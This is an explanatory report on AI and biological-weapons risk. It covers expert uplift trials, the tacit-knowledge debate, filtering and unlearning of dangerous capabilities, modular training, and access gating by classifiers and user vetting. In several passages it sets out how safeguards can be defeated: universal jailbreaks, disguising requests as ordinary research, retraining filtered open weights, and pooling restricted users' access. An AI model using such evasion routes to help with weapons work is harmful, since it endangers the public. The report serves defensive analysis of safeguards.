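Novices are the easiest people to recruit for trials, but they may not be the most dangerous users of a model. Someone with training can ask better questions, recognise a bad answer and do the practical work. Developers have begun to run trials with trained people and report these trials in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards.

Anthropic included two biological uplift trials in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates wrote a detailed laboratory protocol. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the card, average scores ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Protocols written with the model's help still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If each critical failure is enough to ruin the work,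 a protocol with two fewer scores higher but still fails.

Anthropic ran a more open-ended exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Experts had 16 hours to produce reports in one of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the reports written with Claude Opus 5.5.

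No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The participants' estimates of what they could have done alone can't replace a control group, but the low feasibility scores don't depend on those estimates. The experts got a lot done quickly but still lacked good judgement about which parts of their work would succeed.

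A survey of working scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a similar pattern. Researchers use AI heavily, but it helps them less in the laboratory, Hall reported in September 2026 in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The survey covered everyday research, and nobody assigned the scientists to use AI or go without it.

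Anthropic has used results like these to decide whether its models have crossed its two biological thresholds. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help people with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It said the second judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same two conclusions, again with some uncertainty.

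The first conclusion can be reconciled with the Active Site result, because the models in that trial were about a year older and its wide intervals leave room for a meaningful benefit. Anthropic's threshold is also a judgement about risk, which it can make before any trial has shown novices completing the work. The second conclusion depends heavily on people's time. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human effort.

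### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If novices with good advice still fail in the laboratory, the usual explanation is that they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera counts muscle memory and sense memory as tacit knowledge and argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship. On this view, a language model lacks such knowledge because it has learned only from the written part of science.

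In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of weapons programmes. In one example, a Soviet production facility had samples and extensive protocols from the institute that had designed a weapon, but production still took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work with them, and they also had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

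Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that they lack the skill to follow or adapt even perfect instructions. Some of the necessary knowledge is also spread across teams and organisations, so no individual has all of it. A weapons programme must join many stages, each with its own specialists, and may fail between stages even if each works on its own. An assessment that covers only the first stage would therefore overestimate what AI can do.

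Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic manual techniques; weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common problems; and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. They cite the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year as evidence that such skills are common.

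The two sides partly have different attackers in mind. The Soviet programme was trying to produce a weapon at scale, which is harder than many of the attacks that worry biosecurity researchers. A student competition offers teachers, colleagues and legitimate facilities, which someone working in secret may lack. A large programme can require skills that a small attack doesn't, so neither example settles how high the barrier is for both.

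The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. Experts had expected the first core task to be difficult because it depends on careful handling and judging by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group mastered it within eight weeks without one, which supports Jia and colleagues. But 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory and supplies ready for them.

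The reanalysis makes that second figure harder to interpret. Some people failed because they made a wrong choice at the computer, so their failure isn't evidence that manual skill is a barrier. It does fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't recognise bad advice, but that inability won't stop them once the advice is good.

Participants' opinions suggest that text is limited as a way to teach lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, and the AI group became less confident in the models between the second week and the eighth. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey manual skills better than written exchanges do. This limit may apply only to the way people used AI in 2025, because a model that could watch someone work and correct them would provide more of the help a mentor does.

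Repeating the trial with 2026 models would test the main disagreement. If novices received correct advice and still rarely finished, the remaining obstacle would be mostly skill, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects. If many more finished, lack of good advice would have been a larger part of the barrier. The trial would still leave out materials and the work of joining stages, so it could not settle the argument about whole weapons programmes.

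### When machines do the laboratory work

Laboratory automation could make a user's manual skill less important, regardless of how the dispute over tacit knowledge is resolved. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less practical expertise than someone doing the work by hand.

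The work still required human expertise. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replaced its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that the demonstrations covered a limited range of work and did not measure how much a novice would gain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, similarly concludes that automated laboratories can complete parts of the experimental cycle within set limits but cannot do general scientific work unattended.

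The survey also describes a test in which AI systems operated a microscope. Systems that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do well in the laboratory. Like the novices in the Active Site trial, AI agents can have knowledge that they fail to apply in practice. Developers are trying to close this gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw results from routine experiments, because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images.

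A person's lack of skill stops them even if nobody notices what they are trying to do. If a machine can do the missing step for them, someone has to decide whether to let them use the machine. The operator of an automated laboratory can review the whole proposed experiment before deciding, while the developer of a chatbot may never see it.

That protection works only if the operator checks the purpose of the experiment. AutoDNA simulates its instrument instructions before running them, which Turner says can catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in place. A harmful experiment can pass that check if its instructions are technically correct. Turner therefore wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments for misuse, control access and record who authorised each experiment.

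### Which step to block

In the Active Site trial, people were stopped by wrong advice as well as by lack of manual skill, although nobody had designed wrong advice as a safeguard. The original coding did not show this, because it counted 56 of 60 people as making the right choice at the computer. A developer choosing a step to block could have concluded that advice about that choice was easy to get and hardly worth withholding, and might have relied on lack of manual skill as the main protection. When newer models began to give the right advice, the protection from wrong advice disappeared without any change in policy.

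Deliberately withholding the advice might not restore that protection. Participants in the trial could switch between models from three companies, and more than half of those who reached the choice still got it wrong. Switching models is unlikely to help when many of them share the same weakness. But in 2026 other companies' models may give the right advice, so one developer's refusal could protect much less than the accidental failure did.

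The best step to block also depends on the user. Novices in the Active Site trial failed both at making a choice and at the manual work, while the experts who used Mythos 5.2 needed better judgement about which ideas were feasible. Withholding basic laboratory instruction would therefore hinder the novices more than the experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put more of the effort into measures outside AI, such as export controls. These force a secret programme to combine equipment from different sources, which makes its stages harder to join.

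Uplift trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The co-author proposed laboratory trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between, and advised companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This schedule assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot tighten safeguards on the copies people already have.

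The reanalysis suggests a cheaper check between trials. A developer could give each new model the questions on which earlier participants received bad advice, including the badly written ones. Correct answers would mean one obstacle from the earlier trial had gone, though they would not prove that novices could now finish the work. The developer would then have to estimate the remaining steps again before relying on the old bottleneck.

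## Removing one capability from a model

A developer has three main ways to remove an ability from a model. The developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the ability. It can finish training and then try to make the model forget the ability. Or it can steer the ability into a separate part of the network during training and then switch that part off. Each method changes the model itself, so it doesn't rely on a monitor to recognise dangerous requests.

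### Leaving data out of training

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. In data filtering, the developer deletes text on an unwanted subject before pretraining starts but doesn't change the training procedure. The model then learns from the remaining text, including any passages on the subject that the filter missed.

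*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering training documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and approved those with fewer than two, roughly nine in ten. In the second, a small language model trained as a classifier decided which of the rest to delete. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering required less than 1% of the computation used for training.

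The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the text, then tested them on questions about hazardous biology. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the wording of the options. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. However, the questions tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to give practical help, and the models were weaker than others of their size.

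Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one sentence of unwanted knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) kept the documents and hid individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because models small enough for such experiments have no dangerous abilities to measure. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

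It is hard to tell how far commercial developers have gone. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text and plans to add filters for individual harms.

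### Filtering in a biological model

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that learn from DNA instead of text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, lists one safety measure: the training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

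The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked, and Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, ScienceBlog reported. When users asked it to generate sequences for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for the protein model ESM3, which did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks after its developers left out viral proteins. Neither model made up for the missing data by generalising from the vast amount of other biological data it was trained on.

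### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two meanings of the word. One is erasing the influence of particular training examples, for instance to protect someone's privacy. The other is erasing a whole behaviour that a few examples illustrate, which is what safety researchers usually want.

The developer supplies examples of what the model should forget, and usually examples of what it should keep. An unlearning method then adjusts the model's weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main techniques. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, but it tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted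 subject towards random noise while holding its representations of other subjects in place. Barez and colleagues conclude that such methods typically mask an ability but leave most of the underlying patterns in the network.

Further training can restore some of a removed ability, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes about Evo 2, so researchers compare removal methods by how much retraining they withstand. Unlearning does badly on this measure. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical skill took 13 times as much retraining after the stronger form of token filtering as after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

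A hybrid method combines data filtering with unlearning during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some of them aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on these documents, so the model repeatedly lost whatever medical knowledge it had picked up from the remaining text. At about 1 billion parameters, bringing this model up to the unfiltered model's level took over 20 times as much medical text as it did for a model trained with filtering alone. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much.

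Even with the twentyfold increase, the retraining text came to only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. The target was skill at predicting medical articles, which is not the same as giving correct medical answers. On medical questions, the hybrid model still scored lower than the document-filtered model after longer retraining, but by then it had lost its advantage over token filtering. The amounts of text differ enormously between studies because the models, subjects and measures differ, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

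### Training an ability into a separate module

With the third method, the developer keeps the sensitive data but controls where in the network the model stores what it learns from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small set of neurons and other components for biology, trained a model on Wikipedia and then set the reserved parts to zero. For the same loss of other knowledge, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training articles did, but reaching the same general performance took 6% more computation.

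*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, GRAM places one small module for each sensitive domain beside a large block called the core.

The developer labels the training data by domain, and the label determines which parts of the network run and which parts learn. On a batch of general text, the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core learns to work with or without a module. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only about half of them. The other modules neither run nor learn. Specialised knowledge of virology therefore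 builds up mainly in the virology module. If the core learned from more of these batches, the model would become better at virology, but more of that knowledge would remain after the developer switched the module off.

When the model is in use, each layer adds up the outputs of its active parts. With four modules,

output = C(x) + m₁M₁(x) + m₂M₂(x) + m₃M₃(x) + m₄M₄(x)

where x is the input to the layer, C is the core, each M is a module, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. Setting a switch to 0 throughout the network removes that module's contribution. The core is always on. Four switches allow 16 combinations, so the operator can give different users different sets of abilities from a single model.

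### How well the modules worked

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and computer code. Another 160 million tokens, or 1% as much, came from four sensitive domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data, one whose data included none of the four domains and four whose data included one domain each.

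Performance was measured as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for the abilities a developer wants to keep and 0 for the one it wants to remove. GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text and on both the kept and removed domains.

Neither method brings the score near 0. In a smaller trial on children's stories, one removed topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, while the remaining stories scored 0.94 and 0.96. Much of the skill of predicting any text consists of grammar and common words, which the model learns from everything else, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that three-fifths of the specialised knowledge survived. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much help a user could still get. Measuring that would require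 testing the model on tasks.

GRAM used a fifth of the computation because it required one training run, while the filtered models required five. It would save nothing for a developer that wanted a single filtered model for everybody, but it would replace 16 runs for one that wanted all 16 combinations. GRAM also worked with all four modules on, although it had never trained that way. A form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, in which small add-ons for each domain sit on top of a finished core model, did about as well as GRAM with one add-on but worse with several.

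GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. The removed domains recovered to a ratio of 0.85 with filtering, which has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, and to 0.60 with GRAM. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. Nobody can label everything correctly at the scale of a commercial model, so this advantage may matter more there than the saving in computation.

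The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only virology switched on. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, as the models grew, they fell further behind an ordinary model in the removed domains, while their general performance stayed near normal. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend, which they attribute to their training settings.

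Evidence that the removal lasts is weaker. To test this, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method, whose effect mostly disappeared. But an adversary with few resources could retrain a model on that much text, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the ability, even in a filtered model. They also used the same amount of retraining text for every model size. Since larger models are first trained on more text, the retraining was relatively weaker for them, which may explain some of the apparent gain in resistance as models grew.

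Nobody has shown that GRAM works in a model as large as today's leading ones. After pretraining, developers also train such models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this further training would preserve the separation between modules.

### Losing useful work nearby

Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as someone trying to cause an outbreak, so removing it makes a model less useful to them too. Imperfect filters add to this loss by also removing harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues built could catch 98% of the unwanted documents only with a precision of 44%, so 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless.

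Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to neighbouring subjects in their largest models. The table shows how much worse each method made the models at predicting correct answers, compared with a model trained on everything.

| Method | Medicine (target) | Biology (neighbour) | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
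| Filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Every method harmed biology as well as medicine. Both kinds of filtering did about three times as much damage to medicine as to biology, and filtering combined with suppression during training did seven times as much. All the methods did only slight damage to general knowledge, so removal mainly harms people who work near the boundary of the removed capability.

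Some abilities have harmful uses that can't be neatly separated from their beneficial ones. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of programming, which has high commercial value and is also useful for cyberattacks. Barez and colleagues add that removing an ability can make a model less safe. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes.

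One reply is that removal can be more precise. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering could reduce a model's medical ability as much as document filtering does, with less harm to its ability in biology, although the table does not show this advantage clearly. Another reply is that the developer can train two versions, a filtered one for the public and one with the ability restored for trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second from scratch, because Rathi and Radford found that further training could add the missing material reasonably efficiently.

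O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third option, based on a weakness of filtering. Their filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well if the prompt included a passage with the answer. A company that runs its own model could therefore connect it to a restricted database for trusted users only. All these arrangements except better filtering again require the developer to decide whom to trust, which removal was supposed to avoid.

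### Building a harmful ability from harmless ones

A filter can delete a document about a weapon, but a model might work out some of the contents from ordinary science. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model trained without any text on attacking computers might still reconstruct an attack from basic programming. If every piece is harmless, a filter for harmful text won't remove any of them. A filter broad enough to prevent the reconstruction would remove far too much. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of deleting all high-school chemistry to prevent one harmful use.

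Whether this defeats removal depends on the ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In other research, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. The results for Evo 2 and ESM3 also suggest that some biological knowledge is hard to reconstruct. A model can reason from principles of biology, but it can't deduce the result of a measurement it was never given. Filtering is much less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because they depend on programming and logic, which a useful model has to keep.

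Removing one necessary ability is enough to block a dangerous task if the model cannot reconstruct that ability from what remains. Reconstruction is the greatest concern when the ability is only a combination of common skills. Developers should therefore choose an ability that depends on scarce data, then test whether the finished model can do the task, since it may still be able to even when the relevant documents are gone.

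Larger models may be better at learning abilities that filtering was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few it finds with a search tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, also lists outside tools as a limit on what filtering can guarantee. So far, filtering has been more effective on larger models, but the language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Mistral, by comparison, released a model with a trillion parameters in October 2026.

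Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful even if large models could work out the missing knowledge, because the models would have to reason at length, giving a monitor more text in which to notice the problem. This helps only where someone runs a monitor. O'Brien and colleagues found that a different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, stopped it from using passages supplied in the prompt. Filtering could not do that, so the two methods cover different weaknesses, but neither method withstood every attack in the study, even when they were combined.

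### When removal is better than a gate

A combination gate is a more natural way to block abilities built from harmless parts, but removal is better when few legitimate users need the ability or when nobody can operate a gate.

When the first condition holds, removal loses few of the benefits counted earlier, while a gate would still have to tell the few legitimate users from impostors. Removal also stops an attacker from getting the ability through a second account. Some kinds of data about dangerous viruses may meet the first condition. Bloomfield and colleagues divide biological data into five levels by how much it might contribute to dangerous abilities in AI models. They would leave the lowest level, which contains the vast majority of the data, unrestricted. Programming, by contrast, is needed by so many people that a developer would have to gate its harmful uses instead of removing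 it.

The second condition applies when the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't check who they are, see what else they are doing or switch off their access. Any protection the model itself provides has to be in the weights before release. A developer using GRAM could publish only the core, without the sensitive modules, and keep the complete model for users it can supervise.

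Whether to remove a capability from a model is already a practical question in biology. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Evo 2's developers released its weights, code and training data. After the release they could not have enforced a rule against combining the model's abilities, but before training they could leave one group of viruses out of the data.

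Removing a capability from an open model delays adversaries, and the length of the delay depends on what they can obtain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably retrain it for thousands more. They think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The benchmark and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and were a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material.

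Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting access to such data. At the higher levels of their scheme, approved researchers would work with sensitive data inside secure computing environments instead of downloading it. Governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Publishing a filtered model would be less risky if potential attackers could not get the data needed to retrain it. But the scheme mainly covers data that scientists have yet to produce, and it cannot withdraw data or open models that are already public.

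The hardest case is a dangerous ability that many people need for legitimate work, in a model whose weights would be public. Once the weights are public, no one can control who uses the ability, but removing it beforehand would deprive too many users of too much useful capability. The developer then has to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

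## Access rules based on the user and the whole workflow

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can leave a dangerous ability in the model and decide at each use whether to provide it. AI companies came to depend on such decisions in biology during 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from August of that year. The companies had previously argued that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but within three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have them. They then had to keep extremists from misusing the models through the companies' own services and from obtaining the weights.

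### Critical steps and whole workflows

A filter that judges each request separately can catch someone who asks openly for help with a weapon, but it works less well against someone whose requests all look like ordinary science. So developers have also written rules about particular steps of an attack and about long series of requests.

Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, the company looks for the "critical steps in major risk scenarios", or bottlenecks, and applies several layers of safeguards to them. It trains its models to decline harmful requests, gives them standing instructions to refuse, and runs classifiers on queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. The safeguards become stricter when a user's prompts show an intent to develop or use CBRN weapons. xAI therefore withholds help at the hardest steps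 of the risk chain and can give more help at the others. This works only if it has found the right steps, and the reanalysis of the Active Site trial showed how easily researchers can misjudge where a bottleneck lies.

OpenAI's biology safeguards also detect patterns of use over time. Teran described them in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI had mapped how someone might misuse AI to make a biological weapon and concluded that doing so would take weeks or months of repeated questions. The company therefore focused on detecting prolonged malicious use and on the steps where AI help would be most dangerous, rather than trying to block every worrying question.

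OpenAI still sorts individual requests into three levels. It immediately blocks red content, meaning direct requests for help with weapons that have no legitimate purpose. Yellow content could be dangerous but also has scientific uses, so the model usually gives only a general answer. Green content is basic science, which the model can usually explain freely. Automated systems and human reviewers watch for violations, and OpenAI can suspend an account or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

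Anthropic's rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at first focused on whole workflows. When Anthropic introduced its current type of safeguard in May 2025, it said the measures were meant to stop a model from assisting with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" in a way that added to what people could already do without language models. The measures targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards so consistently that an attacker could use one to extract a long chain of answers. Anthropic did not try to defend against every jailbreak or to stop users from getting single facts that are commonly available.

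These 2025 rules come close to a pure combination gate, because they allow access to each fact and block only the assembled chain. Anthropic's later statements suggest that its rules have since widened. In a 2026 post on the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, it warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and that state weapons programmes could use the raw capabilities of a frontier model to speed up their work.

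The change makes sense if the main worry is no longer novices, who ask many questions. A rule about extended workflows has little to detect when a trained team asks only for the one piece of advice it lacks. Stopping the team requires a rule about that advice, which also affects every legitimate scientist who asks for it.

### Adding up weak signals

An invented example shows why a long record is useful. Suppose a harmful project takes 200 requests, and a classifier flags each with probability 0.05. A legitimate researcher also makes 200 requests, each flagged with probability 0.005. If the developer suspended users after one flag, it would almost certainly catch the attacker but would also suspend 63% of such researchers.

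Waiting for five flags before suspending a user would still catch the attacker 97% of the time and would suspend only about 0.35% of researchers. The improvement comes entirely from adding up the classifier's judgements across requests, and it depends on the classifier's errors being independent. If an unusual but harmless research topic repeatedly triggered the classifier, many more researchers on that topic would reach five flags.

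Even 0.35% is a lot of people if attackers are rare. Among 100,000 researchers and one attacker, the rule would flag about 350 researchers along with the attacker. A developer could reasonably have a person review those accounts, but banning them all automatically would be hard to justify.

### Verified users and tiers of access

Developers can reduce such mistakes by finding out who their users are. In 2025, Anthropic described an arrangement under which its classifiers did not block model output for some users. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether each user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

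xAI allows for similar tiers. It may reserve a model's full functionality for a limited set of trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and it may offer businesses different features from those in its consumer apps. OpenAI planned a trusted access programme for biology alongside ChatGPT Agent. Teran asked how OpenAI would vet researchers for it and how the programme would balance their needs against security.

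With vetting, the gate's operator decides based on whether users can be trusted more than on what they could do. Someone from a well-equipped laboratory is more likely to be able to carry out a dangerous project than an anonymous member of the public, but the developer gives that person more help because it trusts their intentions and their employer's supervision. An employee who deceives the employer, or a thief who takes over the account, gets that extra help together with everything else the laboratory provides.

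In cybersecurity, developers have used both tiers and filters. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few dozen vetted organisations, for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 is open to users worldwide, with classifiers that block dangerous or potentially dangerous cybersecurity uses. When Anthropic made the model available again in 2026, it published a detailed list of the harms these classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. A public list lets defenders see which work they can do without special access, and helps outsiders check whether the rule covers a combination or forbids a whole subject.

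A gate protects only the uses it covers. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This doesn't mean any contractor misused a model, but a very large volume of use went without the safeguard, however accurate it was elsewhere. If Anthropic had removed the ability to help with biological weapons from the models' weights, the same oversight could not have exposed it.

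Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how it tests them. He disclosed that by late 2026 the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

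While the pause lasts, the public gets none of the new model's abilities, including the great majority that have nothing to do with weapons. A good enough filter would let the public have nearly all of them. The public also loses more than it would have if Anthropic had removed one dangerous ability and released the rest. But the company can end a pause as soon as the filter improves, while an ability left out of training takes more work to put back.

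### Combining restrictions and pooling users

A developer that gives different users access to different AI capabilities needs to know what happens when one user has several restrictions and when several users work together. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) studied both cases in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, first mathematically and then in two small models.

Vanagas and colleagues treat a model as having many control points, each with a range of settings. A lower setting lets the model use less of the computation at that point. The developer gives each user a capability profile, which here is a list of settings, and the server applies it to each of that user's requests. All users share the same weights, as in GRAM, which switches whole modules on and off. But Vanagas and colleagues adapted existing models instead of training new ones with separate modules.

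The table shows an invented model with three control points and settings from 1 to 10.

| Who is using the model | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with a biology restriction | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben, with a chemistry restriction | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Cem, with both restrictions | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Ana and Ben, sharing their results | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Cem gets the lower of the two settings at every point, so Cem can use only what both restrictions allow. Ana and Ben together get the higher setting at every point, because each can ask the model on the other's behalf. In the table, and for several pairs of profiles in the experiment, this combined access is equivalent to having the unrestricted model.

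A developer should therefore check usefulness for the person with the most restrictions, such as Cem, since it is lowest there. Safety is weakest for the largest group that might plausibly cooperate, so the developer should test that group's combined access rather than only testing Ana and Ben separately. The only way to keep an ability from such a group is to withhold it from every member. A gate that gives biology to one member and chemistry to another cannot keep the combination from them, however well it enforces each person's limits.

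Vanagas and colleagues then measured how restrictions combine in practice. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters. The main one had 84 control points with ten settings each, which allows 10⁸⁴ profiles, too many to try. The researchers instead searched for profiles that lowered scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity while preserving scores in neighbouring subjects, such as college biology, and in unrelated ones, such as philosophy. They used half the questions for the search and kept the other half for a final test.

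On the final test, adding a second or third restriction usually strengthened the first. On average across the combinations, scores on the hazardous questions fell by a further 2.8 percentage points in biology, 2.8 in chemistry and 1.8 in cybersecurity. Some combinations weakened a restriction slightly, but never by a statistically significant amount.

The mathematical guarantee behind this result assumes that lowering a setting never makes the model better at a subject. But when the researchers lowered one control point at a time, scores rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 points. The evidence that restrictions combine safely therefore comes from experiments, and the profiles tested had fairly weak effects. On the final test, each profile suppressed its subject at most half as much as it had during the search, and the cybersecurity profile did not suppress its subject at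 all.

Usefulness held up less well. A restriction that does no visible harm by itself can still make the model less sure of its answers. Suppose the right answer to a question leads the next best by three points, and each of two restrictions reduces the lead by two. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, but not under both. Vanagas and colleagues proved that such losses have no general limit, so in principle two restrictions that do no visible harm separately could together make the model fail every question in a subject.

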